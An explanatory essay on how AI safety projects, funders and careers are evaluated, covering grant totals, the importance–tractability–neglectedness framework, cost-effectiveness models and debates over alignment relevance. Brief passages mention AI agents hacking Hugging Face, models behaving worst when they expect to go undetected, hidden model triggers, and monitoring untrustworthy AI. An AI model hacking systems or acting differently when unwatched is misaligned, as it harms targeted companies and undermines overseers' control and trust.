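# How AI safety projects, organisations and careers are evaluated

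## What is evaluated, who evaluates it and how much money is involved

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes technical research, policy, security and field-building, such as training newcomers. Philanthropic grants fund much of it. Grantmakers and people considering work in the field have to decide which projects, organisations and jobs are worth the money or time. Evaluation covers all of these judgements, whether made before the work starts or afterwards.

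A foundation with $1 million to give might have three applicants who each want all of it. The first is a university group that does interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. The second is a policy group that drafts rules for AI developers and talks to legislators. The third runs a fellowship that pays people to learn safety research under a mentor for several months. Grants of this size are ordinary in the field. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer, offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of between $100,000 and $2 million.

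Each applicant has a theory of change, which is the series of steps by which it expects its project to achieve its aim. The interpretability group hopes to find a method for detecting models with hidden aims, which developers would adopt and which would lead one of them to hold back a model it would otherwise have released. The policy group needs a legislature to pass its draft, an agency to enforce it and companies to become more careful as a result. The fellowship's theory has the most steps, since its graduates must find jobs in the field and then do work that matters, probably through research or policy. The final step in each theory is a lower chance of catastrophe, and the foundation can check only the first few steps.

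Alignment is a narrower term than AI safety. It means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. The interpretability group could fairly call its work alignment research, but the policy group could not, though it might prevent as much harm. Opinions differ on how much of the problem alignment covers, and some have changed. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads a grant programme at the OpenAI Foundation, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, but that he and his colleagues now regard it as one part of a larger task.

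Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever its aims, and capabilities research tries to increase them. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable current models. They employ many safety researchers but also build the systems those researchers worry about, which complicates nearly every judgement about working for these companies or taking their money.

### Who decides

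The foundation in the example is choosing a project, a bounded piece of work with a budget and an end date. A grantmaker, who finds, assesses and recommends grants for a funder, usually prepares that choice. Governments also choose projects to fund. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million for research outside the large companies, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI put $7.5 million into the pool and stated that its money would not influence the selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

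A funder that supports a whole organisation is mostly judging the team, because much of the money will pay for work that nobody has yet planned. The largest grants of this kind come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists several. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, before it had any track record.

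Individuals also make evaluations when they choose a job, and they risk years of work rather than money. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours publishes reviews to help them. Its *Grantmaking for AI safety* recommends becoming a grantmaker, on the ground that one person may direct tens of millions of dollars that would otherwise go unspent. The review discloses at the start that its author used to work for Coefficient and that Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. These ties are a reason to look for a second opinion.

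Grants and job choices often depend on each other. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory and had other offers. Seed money let them start an organisation instead, and she thought they would probably have gone elsewhere if the funding decision had taken longer.

Few people make the funding decisions. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the grants platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026, counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams. Those teams have $1 billion to commit this year, or more than $20 million per person. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient, tells applicants to expect to direct over $30 million in their first year.

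Attention is scarce at smaller funders too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on part-time evaluators (twelve in 2026). TheZvi (2025), who has served as an evaluator three times, reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours in his last two rounds but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he leaned heavily on heuristics.

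### How much money

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

The starting figure is less certain than it looks. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives the same $9 million and credits it to AI Impacts' February 2017 post, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. That post lists spending of $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Its 2017 figure, $10.5 million, is only a forecast, which it calls a very loose guess. The post's figures also include rough estimates of what Google DeepMind and OpenAI spent on their own safety researchers, so they don't measure donations alone.

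The total also depends on what counts as AI safety. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. OpenAI presented itself as a safety-minded laboratory at the time, and counting the grant in full as AI safety roughly quadruples the total for that year. Funding has grown enormously since then, whether or not the grant is included.

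Recent figures have the same problem, but less severely. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Manifund adds up two of Coefficient's public funds and gets $409 million for 2025, though the public database leaves out some large grants. An update to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated the 2024 total for all funders at $111.2 million, well below what Coefficient later reported for itself. Some of this gap may exist because Coefficient counted commitments and the update counted published grants.

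The table shows the larger funders as Manifund lists them. If a funder also works on other causes and the split is known, the table counts only its AI safety money. "Est." marks a best guess, a target or a plan.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B (est.) | Public grant lists for 2025; the funder's plan for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (est.) | The foundation has announced only about $130M |
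| Longview Philanthropy | $60M (est.) | $200M (est.) | A target in hiring material since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M (est.) | $100M (est.) | The most it expects to give in 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M (est.) | A year-end target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | The fund's own totals, all causes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M (est.) | Expected size of its first round |

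Coefficient accounts for about three quarters of the 2025 money in this table and a little under three fifths of the 2026 money. The other rows are not fully separate sources of money. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year. He and Tallinn both back Lightcone Commons, a shared grant round that opened in July. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so the money it moves is theirs.

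Not everything in the table is AI safety in the strict sense. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported that year and assigned 86% of the money to AI. The OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1 billion for 2026, but according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), this sum also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. The part that Zaremba runs, called AI resilience, had more than $130 million in grants close to final when he wrote. It covers the safety of models, pandemic defence, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on young people. The foundation had not published the list of grants by November, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $130 million went to work on alignment.

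In autumn 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round totalled more than twice its highest estimate. Lightcone Commons, which had planned a first round of $15 million to $25 million, now expects about $45 million. Coefficient also opened a programme for founders of new safety organisations, with funding that can range from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

AI companies' stock market listings may bring in more money. Before Anthropic listed its shares, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving of all kinds. Anthropic has since listed, but many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until next spring, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A fall in AI valuations could also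 reduce funding, since Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the existing big donors are heavily exposed to one.

### Why results are hard to see

Funders of malaria prevention can compare deaths in districts that received bed nets with deaths in districts that did not, and repeat the comparison the next year. Saving a child's life from disease or hunger costs about $5,000 at the margin, according to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*. Such estimates let a funder set a minimum return. In global health, Coefficient has asked for a return of at least 2,000, which means each dollar should help people 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It lowered the minimum to 1,000 in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*.

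Coefficient does not apply this bar to AI safety. 80,000 Hours argues that Coefficient probably does not consider its safety grants much worse, because otherwise it would not make them. That may be what Coefficient believes, but the belief itself needs to be checked.

In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%, and an excellent $1 million grant lowers it to 9.99%. With eight billion people alive, the grant saves 800,000 lives on average, compared with 200 for the malaria money. Benefits of this size are why donors accept so much uncertainty. But nobody could observe the grant's effect. Even an evaluator who could rerun history would need about 140 million runs with the grant, and as many without it, to tell the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

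Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular grant. If no catastrophe happens, the grant may have helped, other people's work may have been enough, or the danger may always have been small. If one does happen, it may leave nobody able to learn from it. A grantmaker who overestimates a grant's effect tenfold therefore never gets a measurement that would correct the estimate.

So evaluators use proxies, which are observable measures that they hope go along with lower risk. For the interpretability group these are papers and citations, for the policy group the laws it helped to change, and for the fellowship the number of graduates and where they work. Any of them can rise while the risk stays the same. Researchers may cite a paper because its topic is in fashion, a legislature may pass a law that no agency enforces, and a graduate may go into capabilities research. The proxies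 also have no common unit. Nobody knows how many well-cited papers are worth one law, which the foundation with $1 million would need to know.

Spending is also a misleading measure of effort. AI Impacts noted that if a researcher left a thinly funded non-profit for OpenAI, its figure for spending on that researcher would rise roughly tenfold, regardless of any change in the value of the work. Coefficient Giving also treats its dollar totals as a proxy, but for how many good opportunities it is finding.

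Much of the field's best-known work has relied on grants. Examples from 80,000 Hours include the forecast *AI 2027*, the evaluation group METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws in the US. These are good evidence that grants can change what people read and how legislators vote, but the claim that such changes lower risk rests on argument. It can even be unclear whether a grant helped or did harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising approach. Day to day, grantmakers rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and how similar grants turned out, and they save calculation for smaller questions such as the chance that a bill will pass.

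Accidents short of catastrophe provide some feedback. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, and Redwood Research's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. Evaluators can use a real incident like that to ask whether a given monitoring method would have caught the agents. It helps them much less in judging a training fellowship, whose graduates may not do their most important work for years.

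## Marginal impact: how much difference one more project makes

Marginal impact is the extra good that one more unit of money or work does, given what people already spend. It can differ greatly from the average impact per unit. A field may have done excellent work with its first $100 million and still have little use for another million, which is all the foundation in the example has to give.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

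The usual way to estimate marginal impact breaks it into three factors. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do, tractability is how easily extra resources produce progress on it, and neglectedness is how few resources it gets now. According to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a formal version in late 2014.

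80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the formal version, in which the factors multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. A curve expresses the same idea. Let I be the value of solving the whole problem and p(r) the share of it that r million dollars solve. Then

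marginal value = I × dp/dr

where dp/dr is the slope of the curve at the current level of spending. Multiplying and dividing by r gives I × (r × dp/dr) × (1/r), which is importance times tractability times neglectedness.

Returns usually diminish, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks they most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of spending solves about the same share of the problem. If p is the share solved and r is the spending, the curve is p = a × ln r, and its slope is a/r. With a = 0.05, a doubling solves about 3.5% of the problem. Suppose solving field A is worth 100 units and the field already has $400 million. Another $1 million there is worth 100 × 0.05 ÷ 400 = 0.0125 units. Solving field B is worth only 20 units, but it has just $10 million, so another $1 million there is worth 20 × 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.1 units, eight times as much. Extra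 money does more good in field B until its funding reaches $80 million.

Field B's eightfold lead would not be a strong reason to choose it in practice. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds up the scores. On that scale, Field B leads by less than two points. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident in a gap of four, which is a hundredfold difference.

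AI safety's neglectedness score has fallen by about four points since 2017, because its funding has grown about a hundredfold. On this scale, a problem with $10 million a year scores 8 and one with $1 billion a year scores 4. If nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would now do about a hundredth of the good it did in 2017. But other things have changed, including the number of teams able to use the money, so the actual fall may be different. Still, the case for AI safety can no longer rely on neglectedness as it did in 2017.

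### Thresholds and rising returns

Now suppose that nothing in field B works until the field has $50 million, perhaps because the research needs a large computing cluster. The first $10 million has solved nothing, and an eleventh million will solve nothing either, so its marginal value is zero. Field B is still forty times as neglected as field A, so a donor who looks only at importance and neglectedness will wrongly choose field B.

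A bigger donor might be right to pick field B. If the old curve applies from $50 million upwards, supplying the missing $40 million gains about 3.9 units, compared with 0.48 for the same sum in field A. Even a small gift can be worthwhile if it attracts other money. If $1 million raises the chance that others will supply the remaining $39 million by one percentage point, it is worth about 0.039 units, or three times what it would do in field A. (This ignores whatever the others would have funded instead.)

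COVID-19 vaccines are a real example of a threshold. A reader commenting on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) points out that nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the virus appeared. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would still have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for delivery to billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

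Alignment may be all-or-nothing too, since a method that fails only in the one system that matters may be worth little more than a method that fails often. Kwa argues that logarithmic returns can describe even such problems, because people rarely know how much spending is needed to reach the threshold for success. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the twenty doublings between $1 million and about $1 trillion. Each doubling of spending then has a 5% chance of crossing it, so expected returns are logarithmic even though the outcome is all or nothing. The logarithmic curve results from not knowing where the threshold is, so an evaluator who knows more, as with the vaccine, should use a different curve.

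Kwa also argues that tractability varies less than people tend to assume. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need about 1,000 times the resources for the same 10%, while a single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable. He thinks most problems worth considering fall within this hundredfold range. One of his exceptions is a problem that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation, and some people would put alignment in that category. A commenter cites Rob Bensinger's report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. Anyone who agrees should expect another alignment grant to achieve very little, however large the danger is.

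Returns can also rise, so the next million dollars does more than the last. 80,000 Hours considers this more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area, which matters to grantmakers because they mostly fund organisations. For example, the university group might own computing equipment that it can't use properly until it hires an engineer. In that case, its next $200,000 would do more than its last, even if the interpretability field were crowded.

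### Double counting and moving boundaries

Critics object that the framework counts neglectedness twice. If tractability means the share of a problem that an extra million would solve, it already reflects how crowded the field is. In the original example, multiplying by neglectedness again would turn field B's eightfold lead into a 320-fold lead. 80,000 Hours accepts that informal versions of the framework invite this mistake. To avoid it, the organisation defined solvability (its word for tractability) in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

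This removes the double counting, but critics also object that anyone who knows all three factors already knows the marginal value and might as well estimate it directly. The critics are right where direct evidence exists. Where it doesn't, most people find it easier to guess what twice as many alignment researchers would achieve than what another $1,000 would achieve, and they can look up the spending separately. Their answer about doubling is still a guess, but other people can see it and dispute it.

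The formula fails for a problem that nobody works on, because doubling zero resources adds nothing and neglectedness becomes infinite. 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only if others have bad reasons for staying away. One commenter on Kwa's post had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as an area for donors and decided against it because they found no organisations to fund.

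Results also depend on where the evaluator draws the boundary of a problem. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to such back-of-the-envelope calculations, warns against combining the importance of a broad problem with the spending on a narrow one. An applicant might combine the value of preventing every AI catastrophe with the neglectedness of one interpretability technique that gets $2 million a year. If all of AI safety gets $1 billion a year, this mismatch inflates the result by a factor of 500. Counting only grants adds to the error if frontier AI companies also pay staff to work on the technique.

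Even with consistent boundaries, the three factors compare problems rather than the individual projects a foundation funds. Even if interpretability is a better field than policy on average, the university group could still be a worse choice than the policy group. The framework helps the foundation decide which fields to look in, but to choose between applicants, the foundation needs to know what each would do with the money and what would happen if it turned them down.

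### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a project or person and what would have happened without them. Suppose the fellowship would do 10 units of good, and there is a 70% chance that another funder would pay for it if the foundation declined. The foundation's grant then adds only 3 units on average through the fellowship itself. But in the cases where the other funder would have paid, that funder can now spend its $1 million on something else. If its next-best grant does 6 units of good, that adds 4.2 units on average, for a total of 7.2. Funding a project that another funder would have supported therefore wastes little if that funder also chooses well and spends the money soon.

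The alternative to making a grant now is often making it later. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, as saying that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year. A year's delay matters much more if dangerous AI is two years away than if it is decades away. Delay can also end a project, as it might have for Brewer's two researchers with other job offers.

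A grantmaker's influence through advice is harder to establish. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, start a fellowship to teach practical policy skills, and he made a grant for it. The institute had already considered the idea, but according to 80,000 Hours, his advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead. That may well be true, but nobody can check what the institute would have done without him, and grantmakers have a reason to remember their advice as decisive. People choosing jobs face a similar problem because someone else might do the work equally well.

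Counterfactual impact looks highest for projects that no one else will fund, but other funders may have had good reasons to refuse. 80,000 Hours calls this problem adverse selection. It advises grantmakers to find out whether others have declined to fund a proposal, and to consider whether they agree with those funders' reasons.

### Accepting many failures

Funders who practise hits-based giving accept that most grants will fail, because a few large successes can do enough good to justify the total spending. For example, suppose two sets of twenty grants have the same total cost. In the safe set, each grant has an 80% chance of doing 1 unit of good, so the set does 16 units on average. In the risky set, each grant has a 5% chance of doing 50 units, so the set does 50 units on average. The risky set does about three times as much good on average, but it has a 36% chance of doing none.

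80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to AI safety, but its clearest examples of hits come from other fields. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the agricultural research that enabled the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for research that led to the birth control pill. These examples show that hits happen, but not how often, because nobody has compared them with the bold grants that failed.

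Hits-based giving also makes bad judgement hard to detect. A funder who makes twenty grants, each with a 5% chance of a hit, will see all twenty fail 36% of the time, or 82% of the time if the chance is only 1%. Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence that a funder chooses badly. In AI safety, an evaluator might also fail to recognise a hit. These calculations also leave out bold projects that do serious harm.

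### Cost-effectiveness models

*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* notes that very few people try to solve the equation with real numbers. One detailed attempt was in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and trains researchers, had several training programmes modelled.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work (2,000 hours), done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs meant to fool them. A professor's year counts as ten QARYs, and a year from an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden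 triggers that make a model misbehave, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

The QARYs that one participant produces are

scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

with the integral running over 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it. In the simplest illustration, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates who graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work on adversarial robustness for 58 years, instead of on something irrelevant to safety. That makes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 for the group, or 58 per $1 million.

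The full analysis covers four programmes. The Atlas Fellowship gave high school students a scholarship and a ten-day course. The others are a summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates, a student group at a top university, and stipends for undergraduate research. The table shows QARYs per $1 million as the model adds more considerations, with the final estimate in the last column.

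| Programme | Cost | Number of participants | + career prospects | + ability and topic | + productivity, dropout and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9M | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

For comparison, paying an exceptional scientist to work on trojans for a year yields 170 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per $1 million, and paying an exceptional doctoral student for five years yields 35.

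Most of the fall in the last column comes from treating research as 20% less valuable for each year into the future. Research done eight years from now then counts for 17% as much as the same research done today. The argument for the discount is that young research fields grow exponentially, so early work has more influence on their direction. Others think that the best safety research will need more advanced models, in which case later work could be worth more. The discount rate also affects the ranking. The student group comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

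The other inputs are no more reliable. The analysis describes most of them as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and the modellers had not discussed the figures for Atlas with its main organisers. The weights for different topics reflect the Center's own views. In a comment on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a reader noted that every ability setting in the code seemed to equal one, and asked where the exceptional scientist's tenfold ability came from. The published result does appear to include it, because ten times the ability and ten times the relevance make 100 QARYs for one year, close to the reported 84. With a scientist of average ability, the figure of 170 would drop to about 17, and even the summer course would look better.

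The Center also modelled events for working researchers. It estimated that a $5,200 social at a machine learning conference yielded 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 170 times as many as paying the exceptional scientist. This estimate depends on a guess that the event slightly changed what several hundred people would work on for years afterwards, which funders should question before funding similar events.

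Later models have not solved these problems. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) compared YouTube channels, because data on videos were the easiest to get. They multiplied viewing minutes by ratings for the audience, how well the message came across and how closely it matched the evaluator's values, then divided by cost. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, whereas paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10. The post acknowledges that these are averages, but a funder needs the marginal figure. The data were also shaky. One creator disputed his channel's viewing figures and costs, and his own recalculation raised its score from 18 to 389. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

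*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that a safety researcher's career is worth as much as donating about $5 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. The Center's models counted research up to 60 years ahead, but the student assumes the career ends when artificial general intelligence arrives, after about 3.6 working years. The calculation used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and credited it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its estimate had been 25%. Using that figure would multiply the result by about 33. The model assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%, a figure that draws on a forum comment and for which the student found no empirical basis.

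Grantmakers in AI safety calculate little, partly because the inputs are so uncertain. A single wrong figure can change an estimate by more than any plausible difference between two good applicants. 80,000 Hours considers cost-effectiveness analysis extremely hard in political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, and in original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. AI safety consists largely of those two activities. Grantmakers are also short of time. One request for proposals can bring in 500 projects, and one grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looked for whatever would make him say no fastest, so that he could concentrate on the strongest proposals.

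Models are more useful for comparing similar projects. The Atlas Fellowship did badly largely because it cost so much per participant, and a funder can see that without knowing how much a year of research lowers the risk. The foundation could usefully compare its fellowship with another in the same way. Comparing it with the policy group in QARYs would be worthless, because legislation has no value in that unit.

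## Whether relevance to alignment should be the only test

Alignment relevance is how much a piece of work helps solve the alignment problem. If the foundation with $1 million used no other test, its choice would be simpler. It would reject the policy group, which doesn't do alignment research. It would then compare how much progress it expected from the interpretability group and from the fellowship's graduates.

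Support for making alignment relevance the only test can mean several things. Someone may believe that relevance is sufficient, so all work that helps with alignment deserves money, or that it is necessary, so work that doesn't help deserves none. A funder may also rank applicants by relevance alone and pay for the most relevant work first.

Relevance to alignment is clearly not sufficient, because a relevant project can be badly run or certain to get its money elsewhere. Ranking by relevance alone also ignores cost. Suppose one project would solve 2% of the alignment problem for $10 million and another would solve 1% for $1 million. The first is more relevant, but the second achieves five times as much per dollar. A sensible defender of the test would therefore rank projects by progress on alignment per extra dollar and give no credit for anything else. This version is harder to dismiss,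 and whether it holds depends on whether relevance is necessary.

### What counts as alignment research

The simplest definition classifies research by its effects, so alignment research is whatever makes AI systems more aligned and capabilities research is whatever makes them more capable. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, gives three reasons to avoid this definition. First, people are bad at predicting what research will lead to. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern all life. Second, alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about how hard the problem is. Third, most machine learning research belongs in neither category, since it improves performance on narrow tasks and has little bearing on more general systems.

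Ngo would look at two features of the work itself. One is whether it aims to improve a model's average performance or to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may appear only when the model expects to go undetected. The other is whether it tries to produce good behaviour, as an engineer would, or to explain the thinking behind a model's behaviour, as a scientist would. In his view, work is alignment research to the extent that it deals with worst cases and with a model's thinking. Average-case engineering is capabilities research, and a lot of work falls in between. Ngo compares worst-case work to computer security, which rarely gets done unless it is some team's main job.

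One reply to Ngo proposed defining alignment research by its purpose, as research whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned. This is easy to apply, since researchers usually state their goals. Ngo objected that it would include a company team that trains a more powerful model in order to study it, and exclude people who study neural networks out of curiosity. Under this definition, he said, someone could read every paper by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, and still not know whether they were alignment research. He also feared that grants would go to people who professed the right beliefs.

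His critic agreed that grantmakers should ask whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment and ignore the applicant's intentions. Purpose then becomes advice for researchers, and the funder still has no definition of alignment research. Another participant in the discussion considered Olah's work interesting but roughly irrelevant to alignment, while Ngo thinks Olah has done more for alignment than almost anyone else. If people who know the field well can disagree this much about the same papers, a funder can't expect clear answers from the test.

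Whether the university group gets its grant could depend on which definition is used. Its project does well on Ngo's two features because it looks inside models for hidden aims. If the definition is based on purpose, the verdict depends on why the group's leader took up the subject. If it is based on effects, nobody will know for years whether the project qualifies. Ngo's features also describe a style of research, and a project can have that style with no hope of succeeding. Ngo accepted that a researcher choosing a direction should also consider feasibility.

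Some people use "alignment" in a much wider sense, to mean making sure that AI develops in keeping with human values. In that sense a treaty or a vaccine programme might be relevant to alignment, and the test would exclude almost nothing. In the narrower sense, an AI system that faithfully carries out a dictator's plans is aligned. Using the narrower sense makes the test more selective, but it also leaves out more dangers.

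### The argument for a single test

The argument for making relevance to alignment the only test has three premises: misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk of catastrophe, people can use AI to solve the remaining problems if they align it, and a funder with a broader test will pay for a lot of harmless but unhelpful work. If all three are true, an extra dollar probably does the most good in alignment research.

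Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that well-meant work can miss the problem. In his 2022 essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he went through about a dozen plans and concluded that most did not address the central difficulty, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to carry over to many new areas at once, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but once people became clever enough, they invented birth control. People also owe much of their present ability to culture rather than genes, and an AI system may similarly gain abilities from sources that its training doesn't control.

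Soares asks whether a plan would solve this problem if it achieved everything its supporters hoped. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that this assumes someone can keep a very capable system to a chosen aim, and that nobody knows how to do that. Another plan is to divide AI into narrow services, none of which is dangerous by itself. He regards this as an attempt to avoid the problem, and expects that a service useful enough to matter would bring the whole problem back.

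Soares also discussed image classifiers with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were trying to make AI systems ask for guidance when their training data were ambiguous. A classifier meant to recognise a collapsed lung may instead learn to recognise the chest drain that doctors use to treat it, because the drain is easier to see. Armstrong and Gorman hoped that methods for fixing such errors would extend to more powerful systems. Soares thought the methods were worth having but saw little connection to the problem of directing an AI system much more capable than today's.

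Soares rated two plans more highly. John Wentworth was investigating whether different minds tend to form the same concepts, which might let people find a concept inside an AI system and direct the system towards it. Soares expected this to fail, but he thought success would solve a large part of the problem. He also supports interpretability, but he thought it would solve the problem only if the tools kept working after the sharp left turn, the system's design let people redirect it, and people understood the system well enough to do so. He thought most interpretability researchers were aiming for less than this.

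He estimates that most of the field's working hours go to things other than the central problem. He compares this to a pandemic preparedness field that spends most of its effort getting people to eat better. At worst, he says, newcomers do "capabilities work with a thin veneer of alignment research".

Soares wrote most of these exchanges as dialogues with imagined versions of the researchers, and he didn't check most of them with those researchers. His verdicts also depend on his forecast of a sharp left turn. Someone who expects abilities and good behaviour to develop together, through gradual training, will find several of the plans he rejects relevant. Soares doesn't expect much more evidence on this point before it is too late, so a funder who adopts his standard is relying on his forecast.

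Soares also does not claim that alignment relevance is necessary. He endorses attempts to form an alliance of AI developers and says that good enough global coordination would be a way to win. But he thinks such coordination is very unlikely, and expects that people will need a technical solution anyway.

### How well the premises hold up

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, made up of 8 percentage points from misalignment and 2 from everything else, such as engineered pandemics and wars over AI. If $100 million spent on alignment removes 1% of the misalignment risk, it lowers the total by 0.08 points. If the same money removes 5% of the other risk, it lowers the total by 0.1 points. Work on the other risk does more good whenever a dollar removes more than four times as large a share of it as a dollar spent on alignment removes of the misalignment risk, which is quite possible if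 few people have worked on it. So even if most of the risk comes from misalignment, that doesn't justify ignoring the rest.

Researchers disagree about the 8 and the 2. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks the largest share of the risk comes from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. He gave this estimate in the discussion of his survey of research areas, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied with an estimate of 10% for the risk from misaligned systems if people who worry about the long-term future did nothing extra. Shah was much more optimistic than Critch about how well governments and other institutions would cope.

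Even if misalignment were the whole risk, alignment research would not be the only way to reduce it. A law could make a company hold back a misaligned model, and a good monitoring system could catch one before it did serious damage, though neither would make the model more aligned. The first premise supports at most a test of whether work reduces the risk from misaligned AI, and the foundation's policy group could pass that test.

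The second premise changes the numbers more. Suppose aligned AI would later eliminate three quarters of the other risk. Work done now could then affect only the remaining 0.5 points, and reducing that by 5% would gain 0.025 points, less than a third of what alignment research achieves. A funder who believes this has a good reason to concentrate on alignment.

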